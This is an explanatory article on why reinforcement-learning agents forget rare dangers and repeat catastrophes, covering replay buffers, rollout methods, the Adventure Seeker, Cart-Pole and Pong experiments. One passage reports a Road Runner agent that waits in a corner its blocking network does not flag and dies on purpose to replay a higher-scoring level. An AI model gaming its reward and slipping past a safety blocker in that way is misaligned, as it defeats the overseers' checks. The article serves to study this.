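# How reinforcement-learning agents forget rare dangers and repeat old catastrophes

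## Background: how agents learn from stored or fresh experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network. Such an agent can learn to avoid a disaster and then lose that ability later in training.

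An agent learning to drive in a simulator might crash constantly at first. Each crash lowers its reward, so it learns to brake behind slow trucks and stops crashing. Its training data then contain only crash-free driving, with no examples of what happens when it fails to brake. Further updates to its network make its turns smoother and its journeys shorter, but each one also slightly changes its response to trucks, until one day it doesn't brake. It crashes, relearns to brake, and the cycle starts again.

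Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018, first posted in 2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named the cycle of forgetting and repeating catastrophes after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever push a boulder uphill and watch it roll back down. They give the example of an imagined self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember that it should not.

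### States, rewards and the Q-function

At each time step the agent observes a state *s* (for the car, its speed, its position and whatever the cameras show), chooses an action *a*, and receives a reward *r* and a next state *s′*. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A transition is the record of one step, (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*).

The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today, and a crash ten steps ahead with a reward of −10 counts for about −3.5. The Q-function, written Q(*s*, *a*), is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the Q-function is accurate, the agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest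 value in each state.

Q-learning is a standard way to get such estimates. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with a neural network to make the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Q-learning relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Each transition therefore supplies an update target,

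y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. If the episode ends at *s′*, the target is just *r*. The gap between the target and the current estimate is the TD error (TD for "temporal difference"), and the update closes a fraction α of that gap:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [y − Q(s, a)].

In an invented example, a car is close behind a truck. The estimated value is 5.0 for keeping its speed and 3.8 for braking, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The car keeps its speed, earns a reward of 1 for progress, and reaches a state whose best action is worth 4.0. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6, so the TD error is −0.4 and the estimate falls slightly, to 4.96. If the car had hit the truck instead, the reward would have been −10 and the episode would have ended. The target would have been −10 and the error −15, and the estimate would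 have dropped to 3.5. Braking would then have had the higher value, so one crash would have changed the policy from keeping speed to braking.

How fast this happens depends on the size of the penalty. Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward in training to −1, 0 or 1 so that one learning rate would suit all their games, and they acknowledged that this kept the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. If a crash counted as −1, the car in the example would need three collisions before it rated braking as the better choice.

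Once the agent learns to brake, it produces plenty of data about braking and very little about not braking, which comes only from exploration. DQN followed an ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. DQN lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there, so even a skilled agent made some random moves.

### Stored experience and fresh experience

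DQN keeps the most recent million frames in a replay buffer and trains on batches of 32 transitions drawn from it uniformly at random. If the agent trains on one batch for every step it stores, it uses each transition about 32 times on average before newer data overwrite it.

Mnih and colleagues gave two reasons for replaying stored experience besides data efficiency. First, successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network learns poorly from a run of near-duplicates. Second, the policy determines its own training data. In their example, an agent that prefers to move left sees mostly the left side of the screen, and if it starts to prefer moving right, its data shifts to the right side too. Sampling at random from a long stretch of past behaviour smooths out these swings.

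The smoothing covers only the experience still in the buffer. The DQN agents trained for ten million frames, so at the end of a run the buffer held the last tenth of their experience. The buffer also treats important and unimportant transitions alike, a limitation Mnih and colleagues pointed out, so it keeps a crash only as long as an uneventful stretch of road.

Other methods keep no buffer and learn from rollouts, which are batches of fresh experience that the current policy gathers and the algorithm discards after use. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) runs many copies of an agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At any moment the agents are in different situations, and this variety steadies training, as random draws from the buffer do for DQN. The paper's best-known algorithm, A3C, trains a policy network directly.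 Every few steps, it raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets more use out of each batch by making several training passes over it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which several parallel actors run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, the algorithm trains on that data, and the updated policy then gathers a new batch. To stop the repeated passes from changing the policy too much, PPO removes the incentive to move the probability of an action more than a set proportion, typically 20%, away from its old value. The objective covers only the states in the batch, so it neither trains the policy on missing states nor limits how much the policy's behavior changes in them.

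A replay buffer keeps a rare danger available for training for a long but limited time, while a rollout method discards it after the current batch. Parking experiments in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show the difference. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on perpendicular parking, then on diagonal parking at 25 degrees. PPO's success at perpendicular parking fell sharply after the switch. SAC, which uses a replay buffer, kept the old skill as long as the buffer held enough data from the old task. Reversing the task order gave a similar pattern. PPO and SAC differ in more than how they store experience, so comparing them does not isolate the buffer's effect. SAC's dependence on how much old data remained in its buffer is better evidence of that effect.

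### A table keeps what a network can lose

For a small problem, Q can be a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The update rule above then changes one cell without changing the others. If the car never tails a truck at speed again, the 3.5 stays at 3.5. Lipton and colleagues write that a tabular agent "never forgets the learned dynamics of its environment", however much its policy changes.

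A table of values becomes impractical when there are many states. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours, which allows 128 to the power 33,600 different screens, and a table has no useful information about a screen the agent has not visited. A network replaces the table with a function that uses the same weights for all states. This is called function approximation. The agent can then apply what it learns on one stretch of road to similar stretches, which is the reason to use a network. But because the weights are shared, an update for one state also changes the values of others.

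A network with only two weights is enough to show this. Let the value of keeping speed be w₁ on an open road and w₁ + w₂ behind a truck. After the crash, w₁ is 4.0 and w₂ is −0.5, so behind a truck the value of keeping speed is 3.5 and the value of braking is 3.8. The car then spends its time on the open road, where keeping speed goes well and the targets are 5.0. Four updates raise w₁ to 4.1, 4.19, 4.27 and 4.34, while w₂ stays the same because no truck appears. The value of keeping speed behind a truck is now 3.84, which is higher than the 3.8 for braking, so the agent will keep its speed at the next truck.

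That took four updates, none of which involved a truck. The example is somewhat contrived, because it holds the value of braking fixed, and targets below 4.0 would have made the car more cautious. Shared weights allow the estimates for absent states to change, but they don't determine the direction of the change.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Decades before deep reinforcement learning, researchers who modelled human memory with neural networks found that a network that trains on new material abruptly loses what it learned before. They named this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. Credit usually goes to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) and to Ratcliff's *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990).

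*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. A network first learned the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the additions that involve a two. Within one to five trials, its score on the first set had fallen to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by fifteen trials it was 0%. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. Ratcliff found that networks rapidly lost well-learned items when they studied a series of items one after another.

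French attributes this forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalize. Training on the first set of sums moves the weights to values that work for those sums. Training on the second set then moves them to values that work for the second, and nothing in the procedure requires the new values to work for the first set as well. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on both sets together, it learned both.

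A network that scores zero on old material may still retain some knowledge of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn old material and found that relearning was often quick, although later work found deeper forgetting. How much the driving agent retains affects how many new crashes it needs before it brakes again.

The classic remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with new ones during training. *Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021), a review of replay in brains and machines, gives the example of a network that has learned to classify living things and is then trained on a penguin, which has feathers but swims like a fish. Training on the penguin alone damages what the network had learned about other birds, but training on the penguin together with other birds does not. A replay buffer mixes old and new experience in this way for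 a reinforcement-learning agent, as long as the old examples remain in it.

### Forgetting without a change of task

Most research on forgetting concerns a sequence of tasks. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, sets out to measure how an agent's performance on its first task suffers depending on how different the next task is. In the parking experiments, too, an experimenter ends task A and starts task B.

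The driving agent has only one task, but *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives three reasons to expect interference anyway, much like those in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020). The agent's observations arrive in correlated sequences, the distribution of its data shifts as its policy changes, and its update targets move because they come from its own estimates. Both papers present this as conventional wisdom, which does not show how much damage interference does in practice. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) gives some direct evidence from experiments that found interference within most of the individual games, each of which researchers had long treated as a single task. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) goes further and treats forgetting as a general property of learning updates,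 whether or not anyone has divided the training into tasks.

The 2023 work on interference includes a small example that falls between the two cases. A DQN agent trains in one room of a two-room grid, the experimenter moves it to the other room, and what it learned in the first room degrades. The driving agent, by contrast, sees dangerous situations less often because its own driving improves, and no task boundary marks when it should start protecting old knowledge. It still needs that knowledge because it drives among the same trucks as before. An agent that has moved on from perpendicular parking may never need that skill again, but a driving agent that forgets how to brake will crash. The crash then puts the danger back into its data, which is why the failure can recur.

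### Catastrophic states and danger states

Lipton and colleagues define a catastrophic state as one that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should visit rarely or never. The designer has to be able to recognize such a state, at least after the fact, and the label does not depend on the size of the reward. The researchers applied the label loosely in their Atari experiments, counting every lost life as a catastrophe.

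A danger state is a state from which the agent can reach a catastrophic state in a few steps. More precisely, a state *s* is a danger state if its distance d(*s*, *c*) to at least one catastrophic state *c* is less than a chosen number *k*. The distance is the length of the shortest sequence of transitions from *s* to *c* or, where chance affects the transitions, the minimum average time to get from *s* to *c*. Lipton and colleagues assume that a good policy seldom enters catastrophic states or danger states.

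The definition is useful only because physical environments limit how far an agent can get in one step. A parked car, for example, cannot be underwater a second later. If every state led directly to every other, they point out, all states would be danger states. The choice of *k* also matters a lot. On a busy motorway a collision is seldom more than a few seconds away, so a large *k* would label most ordinary driving as dangerous and break the assumption that a good driver rarely enters danger states. A very small *k* would label only the moments when it is already too late to brake.

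## How dangers drop out of the data and avoidance decays

Lipton and colleagues describe the cycle of forgetting in three steps. An agent trains on experience that includes catastrophes and learns a safe policy. It then follows that policy to gather new experience, in which catastrophes hardly appear. Training on the new experience produces a policy that leads to avoidable catastrophes again.

The algorithm works as its designers intended throughout, yet in the last step, training on good driving makes the driving worse. Lipton and colleagues argue that states the policy never visits eventually make up a vanishing share of the data, whether the network trains on each transition as it arrives, on a sliding window of recent ones, or on a uniform sample of everything the agent has ever done. That share shrinks quite differently in the three cases, though, so the time before the agent's avoidance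 is at risk also differs.

### Oldest-first buffers: eight replays, then nothing

A crash stays in DQN's buffer for a million steps. The tuned version of DQN that Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) used in *Prioritized Experience Replay* makes one update for every four new transitions, so it makes 250,000 updates in that time. Each update draws 32 transitions out of a million, so the expected number of times the agent replays the crash is

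250,000 × 32 / 1,000,000 = 8.

For a buffer of any size N, each transition is drawn (N/4) × (32/N) = 8 times on average. A buffer ten times larger keeps the crash ten times as long but draws it a tenth as often. Because the draws are random, about one transition in 3,000 leaves the buffer without the agent ever having trained on it.

Suppose the car has 100 crashes in its first million steps and then drives safely. At that point the buffer holds all 100, and about one batch in 310 includes a crash. Over the next million steps, the crashes drop out of the buffer one by one. By step two million none are left, so in a run of ten million steps, the agent would train for the last eight million without a single example of a crash.

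Exploration keeps near misses in the replay buffer much more reliably than it keeps crashes. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that a buffer of N transitions holds about εN random actions, or 100,000 if ε is 0.1 and the buffer holds a million transitions. But most of those actions happen when a mistake does no harm, and a good policy usually corrects a single mistake on the next step. If there are two actions and a crash takes five wrong ones in a row, an agent with ε at 0.1 makes all five by chance about three times in ten million approaches. A near miss helps Q-learning only if the Q-function still gives a low value to the state it nearly led to, and the agent no longer has the data to keep that value low.

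In *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) observed a small buffer narrowing in this way. Their agent learns to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent must first swing it to one side to build momentum. The buffer holds 10,000 transitions, or 50 four-second episodes, and the agent explores less and less over the first 500 episodes.

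After 100 episodes of one run, the agent could swing the pendulum up in both directions but favoured one. It kept using that direction for about 300 episodes, filling the buffer with examples of that swing. By episode 390, the updates that refined the favoured swing had removed the agent's ability to swing up the other way. Because both directions earn the same reward, the agent's preference can flip during training, and it then flipped several times in quick succession. By episode 507, the policy no longer balanced the pendulum at all.

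Unlike the car, which loses its avoidance of a danger, the pendulum agent lost a skill, and its buffer was a hundredth the size of DQN's. But the researchers did check that the narrowing of the data was to blame. In a fraction of the experiences entering the buffer, they replaced either the state or the action with a random one and used the true model of the pendulum to recompute what would have happened next. Performance over the last 100 episodes became far more stable, especially with the smaller buffers, and randomizing states worked as well as randomizing actions. The agent evidently needed data from a wider range of situations, whether that data was old or new.

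### Keeping everything: a crash in one batch out of 3,000

A buffer large enough for the whole training run never evicts a crash, but the agent still rarely samples one. If 100 of ten million transitions are catastrophes, each uniform draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking one, so about one in 3,100 batches of 32 includes a catastrophe. With one update every four steps, the agent takes about 12,500 steps between such batches on average.

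The reminders also become rarer as the buffer grows. Between steps ten million and twenty million, the agent draws a catastrophe about 550 times. The next 550 such draws take until step forty million, and the 550 after that take until step eighty million. The total keeps growing, which is an advantage over eviction, but the gaps between reminders double each time the length of training doubles.

The share matters because Q-learning reduces the average squared error over the data. Suppose that the Q-function has drifted and is wrong by 10 on each of the 100 catastrophes. The squared error on each one is 100, but catastrophes make up only 1 in 100,000 transitions, so together they add 0.001 to the average. An error of about 0.03 on each of the remaining transitions would add as much. A network without the capacity to fit everything can therefore lower its average error by fitting ordinary driving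 very slightly better and the catastrophes much worse. The objective weights catastrophes by how often they appear in the data, which understates how much they matter to the driver.

Saxena and Scheinker (2026) argue in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* that uniform sampling becomes less suitable for robots as learning succeeds, because a partly trained policy fills the buffer with thousands of nearly identical records of routine operation. The transitions that mark the edges of a task, such as failed grasps and unusual contacts, appear in fewer and fewer batches until new data overwrite them. In a simple two-room grid, a log gathered with 5% exploration had about 275 samples for each cell of the main room and about 12 for each cell of the annex and the corridor leading to it. This imbalance is mild compared with the car's, and the annex contains nothing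 catastrophic. But the values in the annex depend on its own layout, so training on the main room can't make up for the missing data.

Dilution can affect a network trained to predict danger as well as the policy it is meant to protect. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet over the next several steps, using stored experience that includes the robot's falls. They expect that as the robot improves and falls less, the stored experience will contain a growing share of safe samples, and the predictor will fit the current stage of training and forget earlier ways of failing. They therefore keep unsafe experience in a separate buffer.

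### Rollouts: no push against an action the agent never tries

With a rollout method such as A3C or PPO, a danger affects an update only if it appears in the current batch. If a rollout contains ten moments behind a truck and the policy fails to brake once in 1,000 such moments, the agent makes the mistake in about one rollout out of 100. The other 99 updates contain no penalty for it.

One might hope that the successful braking in those 99 rollouts keeps the habit alive. It barely does. Let the policy choose between two actions in some state, and let a score z set the probability p of the dangerous one, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expected effect of training on z at each visit to the state is proportional to

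p (1 − p) (Q_danger − Q_safe),

where the last factor is the gap in value between the two actions. Suppose the gap is −10. When p is 0.3, the expression comes to −2.1, a strong push downwards. When p is 0.01 it is about −0.1, and when p is one in a billion it is −0.00000001. Part of the reason is that the agent seldom samples an action with a small p. The other part concerns the safe action. When the agent brakes, the update raises the probability of braking in proportion to how far it falls short of 1, and that shortfall is p. A policy that already brakes almost every time has almost nothing to gain from braking once more.

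The force that suppresses a dangerous action therefore fades as the action becomes less likely. The formula doesn't push p back up either, so p would stay where it was if each state had its own score. But in a network, the score depends on weights shared by all states.

*Trial without Error* (2017) shows this effect in an A3C agent that had mastered Pong. The probability that its policy assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion, which is appropriate, and 0.3, which would lead the agent to try the action again. If the policy had just two actions, that range would correspond to a movement of about 20 units in z. The expected push against the action is some 200 million times as strong at the top of the range as at the bottom. Training therefore does almost nothing to suppress the action until the agent starts taking it again, and then suppresses it quickly.

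### Why estimates move when nobody rehearses them

In the earlier example with two weights, four updates on the open road were enough to make the car keep its speed behind a truck. A real network has many more weights, and a typical update changes the value of any one distant state very little, but there are many updates. Suppose that braking beats keeping speed by 0.3, as it did after the car's first crash, and that each update shifts the difference by 0.001. If every shift reduces the difference, 300 updates erase it. If the direction is random, the shifts mostly cancel, and it takes around 90,000. Both are well below the 250,000 updates that DQN makes while refreshing a buffer of a million transitions.

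The drift often favors dangerous behavior, because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and the states next to a catastrophe can be the best ones in the environment. Lipton and colleagues imagine a domestic robot that works as a barber. It receives positive feedback for a closer shave, which encourages closer contact at a steeper angle, until it cuts the customer. A vehicle rewarded for speed is in a similar position. In both cases, most of the data show that going slightly further earns slightly more reward. Without a recent example of the catastrophe, the network extends that pattern to the dangerous states.

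The maximum in the Q-learning target can then pass on an overestimate of the worse action, but not an underestimate. In the car example, braking behind a truck is worth 3.8 and keeping speed is worth 3.5. One step earlier, an action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to this state has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4.42. Suppose the estimate for keeping speed drifts up by 0.8, to 4.3, without any new experience of trucks. The maximum is now 4.3, and the target one step earlier rises to 4.87. If the estimate had drifted down by 0.8 instead, the maximum would still be 3.8 and the target would not change. Such an overestimate in a danger state therefore makes the states that lead to it look better too, so the agent may begin to approach the danger before it has made any mistake there.

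In algorithms that train a separate policy network alongside the Q-function, the drift can also arise through the policy's updates. The pendulum agent used such an algorithm, in which the policy moves towards actions the Q-function rates more highly. De Bruin and colleagues point out that when the agent's preferred swing changed, these updates came to rely on the Q-function in regions where it had not been trained for some time, which gave potentially bad gradients.

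Some of this drift will make the agent more timid instead, but the two kinds of error don't balance out. An agent that becomes too timid about a danger loses a little reward and carries on. If it becomes too bold, it tries the action and corrects its estimate from what happens. This works well in most states, where trying an overrated action does little harm, but when the action leads to a catastrophe, the agent has to go through the catastrophe to correct its estimate.

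The risk of forgetting at least one danger also grows with the number of dangers. Suppose a driver has to remember 1,000 unrelated hazards, each with a 0.1% chance of drifting past its margin over some period. The chance that at least one does so is 63%. Similar hazards are easier to remember because practice on one helps preserve the others.

### A larger penalty needs examples too

A crash penalty enters training through the update target of a crash transition or the return of a rollout that contains a crash. If the data contain no crashes, increasing the penalty from −10 to −1,000 to discourage them leaves the updates exactly the same.

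While examples of a danger remain in the data, a larger penalty pushes its estimated value further below that of neighbouring states. How long this gap lasts once the examples are gone depends on how it closes. If each update shifts the estimate by a small fixed amount, a gap 100 times deeper lasts at least 100 times as long. If neighbouring states pull the estimate back towards their own values, so that the gap halves at regular intervals, a penalty 100 times larger adds fewer than seven halvings. The second pattern seems more likely when a network has to hold a deep, narrow dip in an otherwise smooth value function, though how real networks behave between the two would have to be tested.

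If the agent keeps every transition, the crashes stay in the data, and a large penalty can make up for their dilution, though it couldn't make up for their eviction. An error of 1,000 on the 100 catastrophes in the earlier sum would add 10 to the average squared error, where an error of 10 added 0.001. Standard DQN loses most of this advantage because it clips rewards, and the version that Schaul and colleagues used also clips TD errors to the same range of −1 to 1. A crash then affects the weights no more than any other transition with a TD error of 1. Without the clipping, a rare and enormous error would abruptly change weights that every other state also uses.

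*Trial without Error* tested large penalties in practice. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophe during an agent's training. The overseer then stopped blocking them, and the agent instead received a large negative reward for each one. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate appeared to level off above zero.

### Adventure Seeker: a game with an obvious answer

Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to isolate the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes upwards to the right, and the state is just the player's position *s*, between 0 and 1. Each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the player moves left or right by 0.01, and the game adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the step. The reward for the turn equals the position, so the player earns more by standing higher. If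 the player goes above 1 or below 0, they fall off the hill and the episode ends with no further reward.

The best policy is to go right below some threshold position and left above it. The size of the noise determines the chance of falling, and so how close to the edge the threshold should be. At 0.97, for example, a right step takes the player to 0.98 on average. The player then falls only if the noise exceeds 0.02, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time. A left step takes the player to 0.96 on average, so a fall needs noise of more than four standard deviations, which happens about 0.003% of the time.

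| Position | Chance of falling on a right step | Chance of falling on a left step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.003% | 0.0000001% |
| 0.96 | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| 0.97 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 2.3% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a player who hovers around 0.9 forever has a return of about 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, and a fall forfeits all of it. A right step at 0.97 has a 2.3% chance of causing a fall, which lowers expected return by about 2. The step also puts the player 0.02 higher than a left step would, but this adds only 0.02 a turn until the player steps back down. Stepping left is therefore clearly better. A similar rough calculation puts the best threshold near 0.95.

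DQN quickly finds a near-optimal threshold. But as training continues, the agent swings back and forth between a reasonable threshold policy and a policy that always moves right. The always-right policy takes the agent off the top of the hill within about 25 to 75 turns of each start. Lipton and colleagues saw these swings both when the network trained on experience as it arrived and when it trained from a replay buffer. Over several runs, all the networks soon reached a rate of catastrophes per turn that stayed constant despite further training.

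The shape of the game helps explain why these two policies alternate. A threshold policy and the always-right policy differ only above the threshold, so if the threshold is 0.95, they choose the same action on about 95% of the hill. A network that learns "right is better" from the lower slope will also choose right at the top, unless something in the data continues to show that the top is an exception.

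Falls from right steps near the edge become scarce once the agent has a good threshold, because it then goes left whenever it strays above the threshold and steps right there only when exploring. With ε at 0.1, an agent at 0.97 goes right on about 5% of its visits, and 2.3% of those steps end in a fall, or about one fall in 900 visits. Almost all its right steps from there succeed, take it higher and lead to a larger reward on the next turn. They look like good moves unless the Q-function still has low values for 0.98 and 0.99, where the agent spends even less time. This is an interpretation of the results, since Lipton and colleagues attribute the swings to forgetting in general and do not trace the values near the edge.

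The always-right policy then falls in every episode, which puts the edge back in the training data, and the network relearns the threshold. The researchers remark that even an infant could grasp the gist of the solution. The game has one state variable and two actions, so its difficulty doesn't come from size. But its designers chose it to provoke this failure, with the highest rewards right next to the drop and noise that makes the edge uncertain. A game with the same dynamics and a flat reward would put far less pressure on the threshold.

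### Cart-Pole: four ways to fail

Cart-Pole is a standard test problem that was not designed to study forgetting. The agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force, and a perfect policy would never drop the pole. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen, and the episode ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen.

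Lipton and colleagues found that DQN settles at a constant rate of catastrophes per turn on Cart-Pole too. In their experiments, a plain DQN typically suffered 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while the best agents with a danger model survived millions of steps with a few hundred.

The game has four ways to fail: the pole can fall to the left or the right, and the cart can run off either side of the screen. An agent can keep avoiding one of these while it forgets how to avoid another. If it drops the pole to the right for a while, its data will contain many falls to the right and few to the left, and learning to prevent the first kind may cause more of the second. The pendulum agent's trouble with its two swings suggests that this can happen. The catastrophe rate alone can't confirm it, because it doesn't show which failure happened when.

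### Why the failure rate levels off above zero

Each failure adds data that delays the next one, but the agent loses that data during a stretch of success, which brings another failure closer. Failures therefore keep recurring, but performance doesn't steadily get worse.

A simplified model shows why an agent can keep failing at a steady rate. In the model, the network avoids a danger only while failures make up at least a share *f* of its training data. A buffer that holds N transitions and discards the oldest first must then always contain about *f*N failures. The buffer replaces its contents every N steps, so the agent has to add *f*N new failures in that time, or *f* per step. If the agent instead keeps all its experience, it must have failed about *f*T times after T steps, which is also *f* per step. With *f* at 1 in 100,000, the agent fails once every 100,000 steps on average for as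 long as it trains.

Buffer size doesn't affect this long-run rate, just as it didn't affect the eight replays, but it can affect the timing of failures. With a buffer of ten million, the agent needs 100 failures in the buffer at any time, compared with ten for a buffer of one million. One crash is seldom enough to restore the avoidance, so failures may come in bursts. If they do, a larger buffer means bigger bursts and longer quiet periods. Real networks don't switch at a sharp threshold, and *f* will depend on the danger, the network and the learning rate. But more training doesn't lower *f* in any obvious way, which fits the constant rates in Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole.

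A rollout method can reach a similar balance without any store of data. Suppose that each update for other states raises the score z of a dangerous action by 0.001, and that the penalty lowers it by 0.1 × *p*, where *p* is the action's probability. The two effects cancel when *p* is 0.01. The score falls when *p* is higher and rises when it is lower. In the Pong agent, however, the probability of the catastrophic action varied by more than eight orders of magnitude. Uneven upward drift from the other updates could cause such swings and still leave the long-run average steady.

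*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes similar behaviour in a larger system, where an agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. The researchers conjectured that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, since crashes become less frequent as the policy improves. That explanation fits the loop.

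By itself, a constant failure rate is weak evidence of forgetting, because random exploration also makes an agent fail at a steady rate, as does a network that never learned the hard cases. Adventure Seeker is more persuasive than Cart-Pole because the agent visibly lost a near-optimal threshold and then found it again. In the Pong experiments, the catastrophe rate fell only when the learning rate was set to zero, which suggests that the continuing updates caused the failures.

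## Testing whether repeated failures come from forgetting

Repeated crashes can come from random exploration, incomplete learning, a reward that makes crashing worthwhile, or instability in the training algorithm. To establish that forgetting is the cause, an experimenter has to show that the agent could once avoid the danger and lost this ability through further training. It is harder to show that the loss happened because dangerous experience had dropped out of the data.

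### When failing pays

In an undergraduate thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning per la Manipolazione con Fisica di Oggetti*, Renna (2023) trained agents to push an object to a target in a two-dimensional physics simulation. In one experiment, the agent lost a point for every step and gained a point for finishing the task, with a limit of 300 steps. DQN learned to fail after about six steps and PPO after about eight, while an agent that moved at random lasted about 90. With a discount factor of 0.99, 300 steps at −1 add up to about −95 and six steps to about −6, so failing quickly was the better choice for an agent that couldn't yet do the task.

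Such behaviour can look like forgetting if the agent discovers it late. In one experiment in *Trial without Error*, an agent played Road Runner, a game in which a bird flees a coyote, while a separate network blocked moves that it classed as fatal. Deaths on the first level stayed rare for 16 million frames and then rose almost to the rate of an unprotected agent. Videos showed the agent moving to the top right corner of the screen and waiting there for the coyote, a position that the blocking network did not recognize as dangerous. A well-timed death made the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than it could on the second. Without the videos, the rise in deaths would suggest that the agent had lost a skill.

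Plotting the reward next to the failures helps distinguish these cases, because forgetting should lower the reward and a failure that benefits the agent should raise it. The Road Runner agent's reward fell during a few earlier bursts of deaths, so the researchers did not count them as the same trick.

An experimenter can also remove the incentive to cause a catastrophe by setting a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain from it. In the experiments that used penalties without blocking, the penalty exceeded the best score of an unrestricted agent by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, yet the catastrophes continued in both games.

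### Turning off learning in Pong

The researchers investigated the Pong failures further. They had defined an artificial catastrophe, in which the agent's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen. Ordinary Pong does not penalize this, but a human overseer can easily see it coming and prevent it at the last moment.

The researchers considered two explanations for the continuing failures. One was that A3C picks each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, so even a skilled agent sometimes makes an unlikely move. The other was that continued training was making the agent forget how to avoid catastrophes. To tell these apart, they took an agent that had mastered the game and either kept the learning rate at 0.0001 or set it to zero, which freezes the network. They also had the agent either sample its actions as usual or always take the most probable one. Another network blocked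 the catastrophic moves throughout, so the results count attempted catastrophes.

| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Sampled | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Most probable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random choice alone produced 0.003 attempts per episode, a quarter of the normal rate of 0.012. That difference is only a little over two standard errors, but the difference between 0.079 and 0 is more than four. The frozen agent never attempted a catastrophe when it always took its preferred action, so it had learned to avoid the zone. Some effect of continued learning must have brought the attempts back.

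*Trial without Error* concludes that this strongly suggests catastrophic forgetting. But setting the learning rate to zero stops every kind of update, so the test can't show which kind caused the failures. The swings described earlier in the probability of a catastrophic action, between one in a billion and 0.3, confirm that the policy itself was changing, but they don't show how fast the probability moved or whether it rose during stretches without a penalty.

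A3C's objective includes a bonus for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out, but this bonus is far too weak to bring back an action that has become very unlikely. With the researchers' weight of 0.01, it pushes the score z in the last section's two-action example by −0.01 × z × p(1 − p). When p is one in a billion, z is about −21 and the push is about 0.0000000002 per visit. Updates for other states, acting through the shared network weights, are a more plausible cause of the action's return.

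The highest rate in the table came from the agent that always took its preferred action while learning continued, and it is hard to explain. That agent should make fewer slips than one that samples its actions, but it made more than six times as many attempts. Forgetting could account for this. As the probability of a dangerous move climbs, an agent that samples will try the move occasionally and receive a penalty early. An agent that always takes the top action receives no penalty until the dangerous move becomes its most probable action, and then it makes that move at every opportunity until the updates correct it. But A3C's update rule assumes that the agent samples its actions, so breaking that assumption may also have disrupted training in some other way. The researchers did not test either explanation.

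The frozen results also depend on when the researchers freeze the agent. If they had frozen the sampled agent when its probability of a catastrophic action was 0.3, it would have made many more attempts. The zero for the other frozen agent could also rest on less evidence than it seems to, because an agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation plays nearly the same match each time if the game adds little randomness.

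This evidence comes from one game, Pong, in which the danger zone has nothing to do with winning. Playing Pong does little to preserve an arbitrary rule about the bottom of the screen, whereas a driver who practises keeping a safe distance is also practising part of how to avoid crashes. The Pong agent may therefore forget more readily than an agent whose dangers are closely tied to its task.

### Overestimated values and rapid policy changes

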